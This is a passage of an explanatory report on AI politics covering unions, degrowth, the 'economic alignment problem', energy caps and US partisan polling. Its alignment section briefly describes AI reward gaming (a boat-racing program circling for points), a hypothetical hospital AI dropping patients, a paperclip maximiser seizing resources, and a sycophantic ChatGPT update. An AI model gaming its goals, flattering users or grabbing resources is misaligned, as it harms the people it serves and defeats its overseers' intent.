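Other critics object to the goal or the timing. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs, but a ban on possessing systems with any precursor trait could take away models that researchers already use. Speaking to Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured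 approach". He has called for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Under the bill, the new department must seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect whether or not any were reached.

The ban does not specify who should receive the profits from permitted AI. A company with a charter could keep all its earnings and replace as many workers as it liked. Sanders therefore needs his other proposals to address the ownership argument.

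### What unions have asked for and won

Unions have mostly asked for a say in how employers use AI. In October 2025, the AFL-CIO called for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and a voice for workers in AI research. That same month, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people.

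Unions have won more through contracts. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that studios may not require them to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work. The contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on their scripts. Actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and be paid for them. In Las Vegas, the Culinary Workers Union won severance pay of $2,000 per year of service for members who lose their jobs to technology. Such clauses can be enforceable. In 2025, an arbitrator found that Politico had introduced AI tools without the notice and human oversight its journalists' contract required.

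German workers have rights that do not depend on a strike. Since 2021, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI. In the United States, only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, so most have no union contract that could include such protections.

These gains regulate the replacement of workers or compensate them for it, but do not make them owners. They also depend on the bargaining power that AI threatens. American dockworkers won a ban on fully automated port equipment after a three-day strike in October 2024 closed ports from Maine to Texas. The strike would not have closed the ports if machines had already been able to run them.

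## Degrowth and post-growth: AI within limits

Socialists mostly ask who owns AI and who gets the proceeds. Advocates of degrowth also ask how much AI there should be, so public ownership alone would not satisfy them.

### What degrowth means

In *Defining degrowth*, Parrique (2025) collected 115 definitions published in English and French between 2006 and 2024. He found most of them unclear or incomplete and wrote his own. He defines degrowth as a downscaling of production and consumption that reduces ecological footprints, is democratically planned, is equitable and secures wellbeing.

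"Downscaling" implies a target. The economist Herman Daly compared the economy to a ship with a Plimsoll line, the mark on a hull that shows how low a loaded ship can safely sit. By one common measure, France uses 4.5 hectares' worth of productive land and sea per person, while its ecosystems can supply only 2.4. The French would have to cut their use by almost half before their economy could stop shrinking. Some industries would grow in the meantime, but fossil fuels, advertising and other polluting or inessential activities would shrink by more.

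GDP would therefore fall, which is why critics have called degrowth a "centrally planned recession". Parrique answers that a diet and an amputation both reduce weight, but nobody thinks they are the same. In a recession, companies cut production because they cannot sell their goods, and workers lose their jobs. Under degrowth, a society would choose what to produce less of and share out the remaining work. For example, if AI doubled what people produced in an hour and a country wanted 20% less output, it could cut a 40-hour week to 16 hours and keep everyone employed.

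This answers the charge of confusion but does not show that degrowth would work. Because equity and wellbeing are part of the definition, a plan that shrank the economy and made people miserable would not count as degrowth. Advocates still have to explain how a country would pay its pensions and debts from a smaller income.

Post-growth is a wider family of views that reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) includes degrowth in this family, along with Daly's steady-state economy and Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" economics. Some post-growth economists don't mind whether GDP rises or falls as long as people have what they need and the environment stays healthy.

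### A movement divided over technology

Serge Latouche, the French economist who did much to popularise degrowth, proposed in 2007 that governments declare a moratorium on technological innovation until society had assessed it and redirected research. Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist, by contrast welcomes better technology in *Less Is More* (2020) and objects only to relying on it to make endless growth safe. He thinks greater efficiency would reduce resource use in an economy that was not trying to expand, because companies would not use the savings to produce more.

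Latouche's moratorium would stop work on both a new model that detects tumours and one that targets advertisements. Under Hickel's reasoning, the tumour model would be allowed, but the advertising model would probably count as something society could do without.

In *Digital technologies*, Guenot and Vetter (2022) call technological development an essential driving force of the industrial society that degrowth opposes. But both of their case studies are digital. One is Low-Tech Magazine, which runs its website on a solar-powered server that can go offline in bad weather. The other is Decidim, free software that cities use to let residents propose and debate policies.

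The degrowth movement has only recently paid much attention to AI. Meyers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context*, found that the movement had left its vision of technology "largely unshaped". In October 2026, DegrowthUK (2026) shared "The case for AI degrowth", an article by Matthias Schmelzer and Steffen Lange in the journal Nature Human Behaviour, with the hashtag "No_AI". Campaigners do not always distinguish between wanting a smaller AI industry and wanting no AI. The next month, Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) introduced a proposed Limits to AI Act, meant to contain threats to humanity and the natural world.

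### The economic alignment problem

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo warned in 2018 that superintelligence would be dangerous if it emerged in a neoliberal economy. O'Neill and colleagues develop this idea into what they call the economic alignment problem. Their argument runs:

1. An AI takes on the goals of the economy that builds it.
2. The goals of a growth economy diverge from human wellbeing and from the planet's limits.
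3. An AI built in a growth economy will therefore be misaligned with both.

To support the second premise, they point out that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, which are scientists' estimates of how much disruption the climate, fresh water and other natural systems can safely take, and that billions of people still lack essentials. They also say that once people have met their needs, more income does little for their wellbeing. This last claim is disputed. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found in 2023 that happiness kept rising with income for most Americans, although each further gain in happiness took a larger raise.

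The first premise is wrong if taken literally. O'Neill and colleagues write that developers in a growth economy "would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", but developers train models to predict text, please human raters and complete tasks, not to raise GDP.

A weaker version is easier to defend: the economy influences which mistakes developers make and how long they spend looking for them. Companies decide what to reward in training, and they need customers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users too much. It said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Commercial pressure can also make a company test its models less.

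But an AI could pursue the wrong goal in any economy. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and keep hitting the same targets, without finishing the race. A cooperative that chose the same reward would have got the same result. A public hospital might reward an AI for shortening the waiting list and find that it had removed patients who still needed treatment. A better economy might give developers better aims and more time, but they would still have to get a machine to follow those aims reliably.

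Governments are also in the race, often for military reasons. O'Neill and colleagues describe a race between technology companies and propose democratic ownership and not-for-profit laboratories as the remedy. But states can race without a profit motive, as the Soviet Union did when it built hydrogen bombs. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and the government refused. A country that gave up growth would still have rivals but less money for defence. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. That would slow a military race if the United States and China both joined, but each would have to share research it considers vital to its security.

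Timing is also a problem. O'Neill and colleagues say that aligning AI means "first aligning our economic system", but they also warn that AGI is coming and that society is dangerously unprepared. No rich country has yet given up growth as a goal, and doing so would probably take decades. If AGI might arrive sooner, the most useful parts of their programme are those a government could adopt without first replacing the economic system.

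### Enough instead of more

Their central remedy is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for seeking an option that is good enough instead of the best one. O'Neill and colleagues use it to mean meeting several thresholds at once. A satisficing government accepts any outcome in which every human need reaches its minimum and every environmental pressure stays below its ceiling, instead of trying to maximise GDP. Raworth draws the minimums as the inner ring of a doughnut and the ceilings as the outer ring. Doing better on one threshold cannot make up for missing another, so higher incomes cannot offset a lack of clean water.

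O'Neill and colleagues apply this to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because its only goal is to make more of them. They find such a disaster harder to imagine from an AI whose goal is "getting us into the Doughnut". A ceiling on resource use would rule out the most obvious version, but Bostrom noted in 2014 that an AI told to make only a million paperclips might still seize enormous resources to become more and more certain that it had made them. An AI could also meet every Doughnut threshold by reducing the number of people. Developers could add a rule against that, but they would still face the original alignment problem of having to foresee the next loophole.

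O'Neill and colleagues also want to govern AI as a global commons, a resource that its users manage together. They draw on Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for showing how fishers, farmers and herders could share a resource without privatising it or handing it to a central government. Ostrom's best-known cases involved people who knew one another and could see who was cheating, which is much harder with AI models.

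OpenAI's history casts doubt on the post-growth proposal to turn AI laboratories into nonprofits. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing, and restructured that arm in 2025 into a more conventional company that the nonprofit partly owns. Post-growth advocates can reply that a nonprofit in a growth economy has to compete with ordinary companies for chips and staff. If so, changing one laboratory's legal form will achieve little unless the government also restrains its competitors.

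They also propose favouring "tool AI", which people use for a specific problem, over agents that make decisions for them. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Favouring tools addresses loss of control more directly than anything else in their programme, but it would be difficult to enforce. A programmer can turn a capable tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Businesses have a strong reason to do this, since an agent saves more labour.

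AI also threatens work that people enjoy. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that in 2013 the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be the least satisfying. With 2023 estimates, which take account of language models, that pattern weakened or reversed. The result undermines the hope that machines will take only the dull jobs, although exposure does not mean that an employer will replace anyone. O'Neill and colleagues therefore prefer a job guarantee to a universal basic income, which they fear would leave people without a purpose. Under the guarantee, the government would use the gains from AI to pay people for work such as teaching, mental health care and restoring the environment.

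They also suggest that AGI could help a society allocate goods by need instead of price, since computers could overcome the difficulty of planning a whole economy. This does not fully answer Friedrich Hayek, who thought planners lacked knowledge as well as computing power. An AI cannot use what a shipper knows about a half-empty steamer unless the shipper has a reason to report it. The suggestion also conflicts with their preference for tools, since officials might find it hard to overrule a single system they relied on to work out what everybody needs.

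### Rebound and caps

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheap power. Economists call the extra use that follows from greater efficiency the rebound effect.

Suppose a company uses 1 unit of energy on each of 100 AI tasks. New chips cut the energy per task to a tenth, and customers respond to the lower price by asking for thirty times as many tasks. Total energy is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks, so it rises from 100 units to 0.1 × 3,000 = 300. A cap changes the result:

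| | Energy per task | Tasks | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new chips | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| New chips, no cap | 0.1 | 3,000 | 300 |
| New chips, cap of 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| New chips, cap of 50 | 0.1 | 500 | 50 |

Even under the strictest cap here, the company does five times as many tasks as before. Further efficiency gains would let it do more tasks but could not raise its total energy use.

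A tax could achieve the same total, but the government would have to guess the right rate, whereas a cap fixes the total directly. If the price of a task falls in proportion to its energy use, and demand always responds to price as it did in this example, the tax would have to slightly more than double the new price to keep energy use at 100 units. A government that underestimated demand would set the tax too low.

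Neither policy ensures that the most valuable tasks get done. Under the cap of 100, customers want 2,000 more tasks than the company can do, and an advertiser may outbid a hospital for the limited capacity. A government that wants to protect the hospital's access has to reserve capacity for it. A cap in one country may also push data centres into another.

Total energy use does not always rise. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres had increased their computing output more than sixfold since 2010 while using only about 6% more energy. The plateau ended, and American data centres more than doubled their electricity use between 2018 and 2023. Rebound probably explains only part of this rise, because companies were also building new kinds of AI that needed far more computing. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) warns that efficiency claims about data centres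 and AI can become greenwashing.

Vanderbauwhede's paper *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, presented in September 2026, estimates emissions under growth scenarios from the International Energy Agency and the consultancy McKinsey. In the worst case, AI data centres would use up the world's entire carbon budget for 2040. This is a reason to question the industry's plans but not a forecast, since shortages of chips, power or customers could prevent such growth. The paper also finds that making the servers and building the data centres might emit about as much as running them. A cap on data centres' electricity would miss the emissions from manufacturing and construction.

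### Could AI make growth harmless?

Many economists expect countries to decouple growth from environmental damage, meaning that GDP rises while the damage falls. The Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch argued in June 2026 that the case for degrowth was at best outdated. Parrique (2026), in *A response to the Financial Times*, reviewed the studies Burn-Murdoch cited and accused him of overstating their findings.

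Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found in 2023 that 11 rich countries had partly decoupled growth from carbon emissions, cutting their emissions while their economies grew. But at the rates they had achieved, these countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. AI could raise those rates by helping to design better batteries or run electricity grids.

Faster growth would also make the task harder. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, as some enthusiasts hope, the economy would be almost 14 times as large after ten years. To halve total environmental damage over that time, a country would have to cut the damage per dollar of output by about 96%. Clean electricity might make such a cut possible for carbon emissions, but it would be much harder for mining and land use.

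O'Neill and colleagues reply that the world already has the technology to deal with climate change, but politics and vested interests block its use. They have a point, but it also counts against degrowth. If politics stops countries from replacing fossil fuels with cheaper renewable energy, it will be a much greater obstacle to getting voters to consume less.

### Is AI a convivial tool?

The social critic Ivan Illich argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that some tools, which he called convivial, increase their users' autonomy, while others make people dependent on experts and large organisations. Andrea Vetter later turned the idea into a matrix for judging technologies by five criteria: how they affect relationships between people, who can make and use them, how easily people can adapt them, how they affect living things and whether they suit their setting. She applies each criterion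 to a technology's materials, production, use and infrastructure.

Meyers applied the matrix to predictive maintenance, in which sensors monitor a factory's machines and a machine-learning program predicts when one will need repair. This is a favourable case for AI, because early repairs can prevent leaks and waste and help machines last longer. It still had three serious limitations:

- Complexity. Only a handful of companies can make the chips, and workers often cannot understand or change the program that monitors their machines.
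- Environmental impact. The electronics need mined materials and a lot of energy, and they produce toxic waste.
- Infrastructure. Constant monitoring produces so much data that many factories depend on distant cloud companies to handle it.

Meyers thinks these limitations apply to all machine learning, though less severely to small, simple models. This challenges O'Neill and colleagues' claim that AI can be convivial when it operates as a tool. Predictive maintenance does one narrow job and has no goals, yet the factory still depends on foreign experts and someone else's servers. Choosing tools over agents may keep people in charge of decisions but leave them just as dependent on large technology companies.

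But the test may be too strict. Meyers concedes that parts of the matrix count against most digital technologies, even smartphones. Illich himself gave the telephone as an example of a convivial tool because people can say what they like on it, although it needs a vast network that few of its users understand. The matrix also does not specify how many faults rule a technology out.

Illich thought a good society could include some tools that were not convivial, as long as there was a healthy balance. Meyers therefore leaves room for some machine learning and suggests improvements, such as models that people can inspect, recycled electronics, community-run servers and a say for workers in how their employers use AI. These might suit a small model in a factory, but a community could not easily run a frontier model, which needs an enormous data centre.

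### Decomputing

Dan McQuillan, an academic at Goldsmiths, University of London, would give AI a much smaller role. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, he combines degrowth with a political critique of technology and calls the result "decomputing". He argues that AI depends on huge data centres and pools of data, that this scale concentrates power, and that large, centralised institutions are easy for authoritarians to take over. His example is the Department of Government Efficiency, whose staff had 30 days to review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. They used an ordinary language model and told it to label contracts for cancellation "munchable".

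McQuillan wants union branches, parent-teacher associations and activist groups to form "people's councils" on AI. The councils would ask Vetter's questions about each new technology and organise against it if the answers were bad. He prefers direct resistance to data centres over appeals to the authorities, who he thinks have already given in to the industry. In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026), he also rejects "digital sovereignty", the idea that countries should build their own AI to avoid depending on American companies. He thinks national AI would strengthen the same centralised systems.

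The veterans' contracts are better evidence against centralised power than against large-scale AI. The officials could have done similar damage with a small model, or with a few clerks following bad instructions. The damage was possible because so few people could cancel so many contracts. McQuillan's strategy also has a practical limit. If a council keeps a data centre out of its town, the company can build in the next county unless a wider law stops it. Still, opponents who win in enough places can slow the whole industry, whether or not they believe in superintelligence.

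### Degrowth and an AI pause

Some people sympathetic to degrowth accuse effective altruists of a double standard. Many effective altruists want to pause AI development and reject the argument that AI is good and nobody could stop it. But they often dismiss degrowth by saying that growth is good and rich countries would never give it up. Those who make this criticism think such objections defeat either both causes or neither.

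The arguments have a similar structure. Each rests on the claims that an activity threatens a catastrophe, that stopping or shrinking it would reduce the danger, that the benefits of doing so would outweigh the drawbacks, and that people could do it. But arguments with the same structure can have different premises, so a person can consistently accept one and reject the other.

People who want an AI pause usually fear extinction, whereas few climate scientists expect global warming to kill everyone. Degrowth advocates can reply that ecological collapse might permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Someone who thought such a collapse had a 10% chance of happening within a dozen years might well support degrowth for the same reasons others support a pause.

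The remedies would also work differently. If AI research is the danger, stopping it removes the source. But if a country cut its output by 20% and changed nothing else, its carbon emissions would fall by only about 20%, and stopping global warming requires cutting them almost to zero. Most of the reduction would have to come from clean technology with or without degrowth, though a smaller economy would need fewer solar panels and power lines.

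A pause would make people wait for future benefits, while degrowth would take away things that many of them already have, and people generally resent a loss more than a missed gain. A pause would also apply directly to a few laboratories and chipmakers, whereas degrowth would affect almost every business and household in a rich country. However, a country can reduce its footprint alone, while one that pauses AI alone may just fall behind.

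These differences make a pause easier to defend than degrowth for someone who thinks superintelligence is near and dangerous, but someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy and takes ecological limits seriously will conclude the opposite. The accusation of a double standard is partly fair, because "it will never happen" is a weak reply to either proposal unless the critic has weighed the proposal's downsides against the danger it is meant to prevent.

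Degrowth advocates and people who fear superintelligence could both support a cap on computing power, but it would serve degrowth more reliably. Preventing a data centre from opening avoids the electricity and servers it would have used. But a laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power can still make its models more capable by improving its algorithms, so people who fear superintelligence would also need limits on what models can do.

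## How far the public divides by party

Professional policy advocates lead most of the camps described so far. Most voters belong to none of them, and pollsters usually group voters by party instead. In American surveys from 2025 and 2026, the gap between Republicans and Democrats on AI ranges from 1 to 36 percentage points, depending on the question.

### What the main surveys found

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew asked 3,605 adults in March 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI, and 5,023 adults that June how they felt about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll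 of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18–21 September. Navigator Research, which works for the Democratic side, covers an October poll in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

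| Answer | Survey | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 36% | 41% | 5 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 54% | 36% | 18 |
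| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 58% | 80% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 29% | 53% | 24 |

Annenberg's sample included 515 Republicans and 643 Democrats, so the margin of error on a difference between the parties is about seven points. Smaller gaps, such as the five-point gap on AI's impact, may be due to chance.

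### How strongly people worry

Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). Someone slightly uneasy and someone terrified would give the same answer. YouGov's figures, by contrast, include only people who call the risks "very serious".

Most Democrats and Republicans are concerned about AI, but Democrats are more often very concerned. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers asked 1,397 adults in March, "How concerned are you about AI". Among Democrats, 49% were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans, a gap of 21 points. Adding those who were somewhat concerned raises the figures to 89% and 78% and reduces the gap to 11 points.

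How strongly people answer does not fully explain why polls differ on the party gap. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. Nearly equal shares of Democrats (49%) and Republicans (47%) chose one of the two strongest answers. The parties may have moved apart in the five months before Quinnipiac's poll, or people may answer differently when asked about risks to society instead of their own concern.

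Age and experience with AI also predict some opinions better than party does. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 gave the two strongest answers on risk, compared with 44% of people over 64. Annenberg found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This 25-point gap is five times the gap between the parties. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so the gap does not show that using AI makes people like it.

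### More regulation, and by whom

Navigator's finding that most Republicans want more regulation is convenient for Democrats, but other pollsters have found much the same. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats favoured stricter regulation (reported in Yam News, 2026).

Annenberg asked people whether the government had done too little, too much, or about the right amount to regulate AI. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said too much. The parties differed mainly over whether the present rules were enough, with 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats choosing "about the right amount". Few people in either party therefore share the view, common among libertarians and the technology right, that AI is already regulated too much. However, some opponents of new rules probably chose "about the right amount", since Congress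 had passed no general AI law.

Most voters have also not joined the fight over preemption. In an earlier survey, in February and March 2026, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on AI. In each party, 15% chose the states, while 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose the federal government. The rest were unsure. These answers don't show support for preemption, because Congress could take the lead and still let states pass stricter laws.

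Republicans are more willing to oppose nearby data centres than to support limits on building them. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their own area, but only 43% of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted to restrict construction. The figure for Democrats was 69% in both polls.

Questions about trust measure opinions of the government as well as of AI. Two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Pew found that Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI more than Democrats did. Anderson and Bishop report that the gap reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats trusted to regulate AI effectively, compared with a third of Republicans.

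Mentioning Trump widens the gap much further. *Trump and AI* is a one-page summary of a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September 2026. It names no sponsor, which is a reason for some caution. In the poll, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI. But 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of 36 points. Far more Republicans (77%) approved of his presidency than of his AI policy, on which 42% of them had no opinion.

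AP-NORC asked which goals should be very or extremely important to the government. Labow reports that the parties gave similar weight to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more weight to the environment (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

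### Slowing down if China might gain

In September 2026 Politico polled more than 2,000 adults and compared people who had voted for Trump in 2024 with those who had voted for Kamala Harris. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. More Harris voters (58%) than Trump voters (44%) supported a pause in development, while 40% of Trump voters wanted companies to keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

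Support weakened when the pollster mentioned a downside. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that the public was split on whether to slow down and "potentially fall behind" other countries to reduce the danger. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping America's lead.

These answers can be consistent. Someone asked about a pause may imagine every country pausing. If the pollster then says that America might fall behind, the same person may expect China to build the dangerous system anyway. Such a person would fear AI, support a treaty that bound both countries and oppose a slowdown by America alone. They will say they support slowing down if the question omits China, but may say they oppose it if the question includes China.

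Support also depends on which drawback pollsters mention. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Quinnipiac mentioned delay in that question, but no rival who might benefit from it. When Quinnipiac offered four choices about the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. In Politico's poll, 48% of adults favoured a pause, but some of them might have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered it.

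### How the gap has moved since 2021

When the Pew Research Center first asked in 2021 whether people were more concerned or excited about AI, Republicans were the more worried party. Only 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By 2023 the figure was 46% for Democrats and 59% for Republicans. Republicans then became less worried and Democrats more so, until the share was about 50% in both parties in June 2025. Concern among the public as a whole changed little after 2023, even though the parties moved in opposite directions. It was 52% in 2023 and again in June 2026.

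In 2026 Democrats were the more worried party in the Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and YouGov polls. The gap between the parties reached more than 20 points, compared with one point in Pew's 2025 result. Some of that increase may be real, but these polls cannot show how much, because the pollsters asked different questions and the later questions tended to call for stronger opinions.

Annenberg asked the same questions twice in 2026, about four months apart, and the gap between the parties did not grow. The gap on whether the government had done too little fell from 24 points to 22. The gap on opposition to local data centres fell from 18 points to 15, because opposition rose more among Republicans (from 39% to 54%) than among Democrats (from 57% to 69%). These changes in the gap are too small to show that the parties were converging again, but they don't suggest that Republicans were becoming more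 comfortable with AI.

Democrats have also become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. Overall, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to do so, up from 62% in 2024. Good Morning America reported that the share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, and suggested that the change of president might be the reason.

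### Companies and parties

Republicans have also become friendlier than Democrats to AI companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of America's best-known companies. OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, The Washington Times (May 2026) reported. Nvidia, Meta and X also had better reputations among Republicans. Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only one point. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans, so the newspaper exaggerated when it wrote that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies.

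Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll found that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead. In April, a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters had put Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error.

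Nearly everyone in the Fox poll picked a party. When AP-NORC let people answer that neither party would do a good job, 39% said so, 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better on AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters that ended on 3 March, 33% considered both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them, the Washington Times reported (March 2026). A forced choice probably measures general feelings about the parties more than views of their AI policies.

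### Seven countries compared

Outside the United States, the division between left and right seems to matter little. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". Support was strong in all seven countries, and neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted it. Support was higher among people who thought AI was risky and among people who knew more about AI.

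Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary independently and at random, so that the effect of each feature can be measured. Each proposal put innovation or safety first, gave authority to government or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of either other feature. People on the left and right had similar preferences. Americans preferred safety and government authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

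The study does not contradict the American polls, because it tested ideology across all seven countries combined, and a division in the United States could disappear in the average. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in Brazil and China, and an American's party is not the same as a position on that scale. The experiment did find that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Since such people are more likely to write policy, officials may hear less support for safety than the public would express.

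### What the polls cannot show

People can tell a pollster they are "very concerned" about AI without giving anything up, and most of these surveys did not ask what they would give up, which would better show how strongly they hold that view. Navigator came closer to measuring this by having people choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. The November exit poll made AI look like a higher priority, but it asked about AI by name, which makes an issue seem more important than having people pick it from a list does.

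The polls also cannot show which opinions would last once voters hear campaign advertisements and arguments from both sides. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centres, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others. So opinions were fairly stable, but many people changed their answers within months. The second survey ended in July, before the researchers' warnings in September and most of the midterm campaign.

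Each party's voters include people from different ideological camps. Steve Bannon's followers and Marc Andreessen's admirers may both tell a pollster that they are Republicans, and their opposite views on AI are then combined into one percentage. Pollsters rarely measure libertarians separately, partly because ordinary samples contain too few of them. If one in ten of the Republicans in Annenberg's sample were libertarian, there would be about 50, and the margin of error for that group would be about 18 points either way. Socialists and degrowth advocates are just as hard to find among Democrats. To compare the camps, a pollster would need a much larger sample and questions about the state, property and growth as well as AI.

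## Why affiliation shapes arguments about regulation

Knowing someone's party helps predict what they will say about AI regulation, but it does not explain why they say it. There are five common explanations:

- Sincere differences in values. People accept the same facts but weigh liberty, equality and safety differently.
- Elite cues. People take the position of a party leader or another figure they trust.
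- Identity-protective reasoning. People judge evidence in ways that defend the beliefs of their group, because dissent could cost them friends or standing.
- Solution aversion. People deny a problem, or play it down, because they dislike the remedy.
- Material interest. People favour what benefits them, their employer or, if they are politicians, their donors.

Several of these can be true of one person. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what would change that person's mind.

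### What each explanation predicts

If values explain opinions about AI, people with the same values should agree even when they belong to different parties, and learning who sponsored a bill should not change their view of it. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, a survey of 3,524 American adults, found that individualism, egalitarianism and a general dislike of risk were important drivers of opinion.

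If people take their cues on AI regulation from political leaders, they should change their views after their leader does, in whichever direction the leader goes. People who know little about AI should change their views most.

If reasoning is identity-protective, knowledge should make the division worse, because skilled reasoners are better at finding fault with unwelcome evidence. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this with 1,111 Americans. When a table of numbers was about a skin cream, people who were good at arithmetic usually interpreted it correctly. When the same numbers were about gun control, those people were the most politically divided. Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. If the theory applies to AI, partisans who understand computers should disagree more than novices about what the Hugging Face attack showed.

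Only solution aversion predicts that people's belief in a danger will depend on the proposed remedy, even if nobody mentions a party or a leader.

Material interest predicts divisions inside each party, such as between a Republican who invests in chips and one whose job a chatbot can do. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected their support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution.

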